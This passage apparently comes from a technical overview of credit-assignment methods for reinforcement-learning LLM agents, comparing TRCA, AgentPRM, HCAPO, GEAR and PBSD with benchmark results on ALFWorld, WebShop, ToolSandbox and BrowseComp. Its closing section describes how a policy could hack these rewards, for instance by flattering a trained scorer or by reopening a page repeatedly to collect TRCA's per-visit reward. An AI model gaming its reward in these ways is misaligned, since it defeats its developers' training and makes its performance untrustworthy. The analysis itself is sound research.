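Removing either reward made TRCA perform worse on all three kinds of task, and removing the breakthrough reward had the larger effect. Using only the breakthrough reward lowered the small model's ALFWorld score from 92.0 to 88.3. That setting also removes every penalty for invalid actions, which may explain part of the drop. The ablations don't vary the rules, so it is unclear how much TRCA depends on GPT-5.6 Sol writing good ones.

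### Trained scorers and hindsight

AgentPRM uses a separately trained model to predict the chance of success after each action. Xi and colleagues call this prediction *promise*, and its change from the previous action *progress*. Training penalises errors in both:

loss = error in promise + β × error in progress

The second term gives more weight to differences between neighbouring actions, which PPO's value network failed to capture in the VinePPO experiments. It adds no new information, because a model that predicted promise perfectly would also predict progress correctly.

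AgentPRM also computes the training target for each action from its own predictions for later actions in the same attempt and from the final outcome, instead of sampling extra rollouts from every action. This takes less computation, but errors in the predictions can carry over into the targets.

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM with beam search on WebShop, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. When they widened the search from two partial attempts with two candidates each to eight partial attempts with eight candidates each, the score rose from 61.0 to 76.0. With a scorer that predicted only promise, the same change raised the score from 50.5 to 54.5. When an ORM guided a much smaller policy, the score fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search widened, probably because a wider search found more actions that the ORM scored too highly.

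HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), needs no separate scorer. After an attempt ends, the policy processes it again with the outcome in the prompt, much like the self-teacher in SDPO. Actions that become more probable given the outcome get more credit. According to the paper, small models may judge their actions imprecisely, and adding the outcome makes the policy's prompts unlike its usual ones. In the comparison with TRCA, HCAPO scored only 0.3 and 0.6 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld.

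Scoring steps in hindsight can also undervalue those that gather information. If the prompt reveals that the server reads the second file, the agent has no reason to test the first one. The nonsense line then looks less probable and loses credit, even though the agent needed it to find the right file.

### How large a step should be

GEAR and PBSD both use hindsight to adjust GRPO's weights within an attempt, but they adjust different units. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for tokens that become much less probable when the correct answer is in the prompt. These are often words such as "so" and "but", where the reasoning changes direction. GEAR starts a segment at such a token and ends it when the policy's uncertainty about the next token exceeds 1.5 times its level at the start. Every token in the segment gets the first token's score, while tokens outside segments keep their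 own.

GEAR multiplies the GRPO weight by a number between 0.9 and 1.1. It gives segments that diverge from the answer-informed model less credit in successful attempts and a larger penalty in failed ones. Although this adjustment is small, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GEAR scored 53.7 per cent on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, compared with 38.3 per cent when trained with GRPO.

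To test the choice of segments, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool. Accuracy on held-out problems was 67.6 per cent with GRPO, 73.9 with GEAR, 68.3 with a separate score for each token and 68.2 with a new segment at each tool call. Tool calls therefore seem to be poor segment boundaries in this setting. But the result is sensitive to GEAR's settings, as doubling the threshold for starting a segment lowered accuracy to 69.3 and removed most of the gain.

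In *PBSD*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead give each turn one score. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching the web, with up to 300 turns per attempt. To score a turn, they sum SDPO's log ratio over the turn's tokens, using the correct answer as the feedback. A positive score means the turn makes the correct answer more probable.

PBSD gives such turns more credit in successful attempts and a smaller penalty in failed ones. Its multiplier stays between 0.9 and 1.1 and reaches these limits when the score is only about 0.01 from zero, so very strong evidence counts no more than fairly weak evidence. PBSD leaves the GRPO weights of about 30 per cent of turns unchanged because their scores are so close to zero.

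The table shows accuracy on 200 validation questions and on 300 questions from BrowseComp, a difficult web-search benchmark.

| Training | Validation | BrowseComp sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.75 | 29.83 |
| GRPO | 38.25 | 32.33 |
| GEAR | 36.50 | 32.00 |
| PBSD | 40.87 | 35.83 |

GEAR did slightly worse than GRPO here, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of step size. Tian and colleagues used a higher threshold for starting GEAR's segments than Li and colleagues had, and PBSD also filters out weak scores. Without that filter, PBSD's validation accuracy was 34.87 per cent, below GRPO's, so noisy credit for individual turns can be worse than equal credit for all of them.

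The starting model scored 44.7 per cent on the full BrowseComp benchmark with four times the context length used in training. Training with GRPO lowered the score to 40.1 per cent, while training with PBSD raised it to 46.2 per cent. The PBSD policy also took more turns and wrote fewer tokens in total, so hindsight scoring evidently did not discourage it from searching.

The best step size probably depends on the task. A turn in mathematics can contain pages of reasoning with a mistake in one phrase, while a turn in a web search may contain little more than a query. The best size also depends on the signal. TRCA's rules detect changes in the environment, so they can't distinguish parts of an action, whereas GEAR and PBSD can compute a log ratio for any stretch of text.

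### Judges that a policy could flatter

AgentPRM is the most exposed to reward hacking because it is a separately trained scorer. HCAPO, GEAR and PBSD rely on the policy's own probabilities, so they have no separate scorer to exploit. But the policy could still learn to write actions that look probable in hindsight whether or not they help.

In GEAR and PBSD, the outcome determines whether a weight is positive or negative, and the model's judgement can change its size by at most 10 per cent. But both methods need a correct answer in the prompt, and Tian and colleagues point out that open-ended tasks may have several valid answers or none that anyone can verify.

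A policy trained with TRCA has no judge model to exploit, but it can still exploit TRCA's rules. An agent that kept reopening a relevant page could earn 0.04 per visit under the budgets in the earlier illustration, unless another rule detected the repetition.
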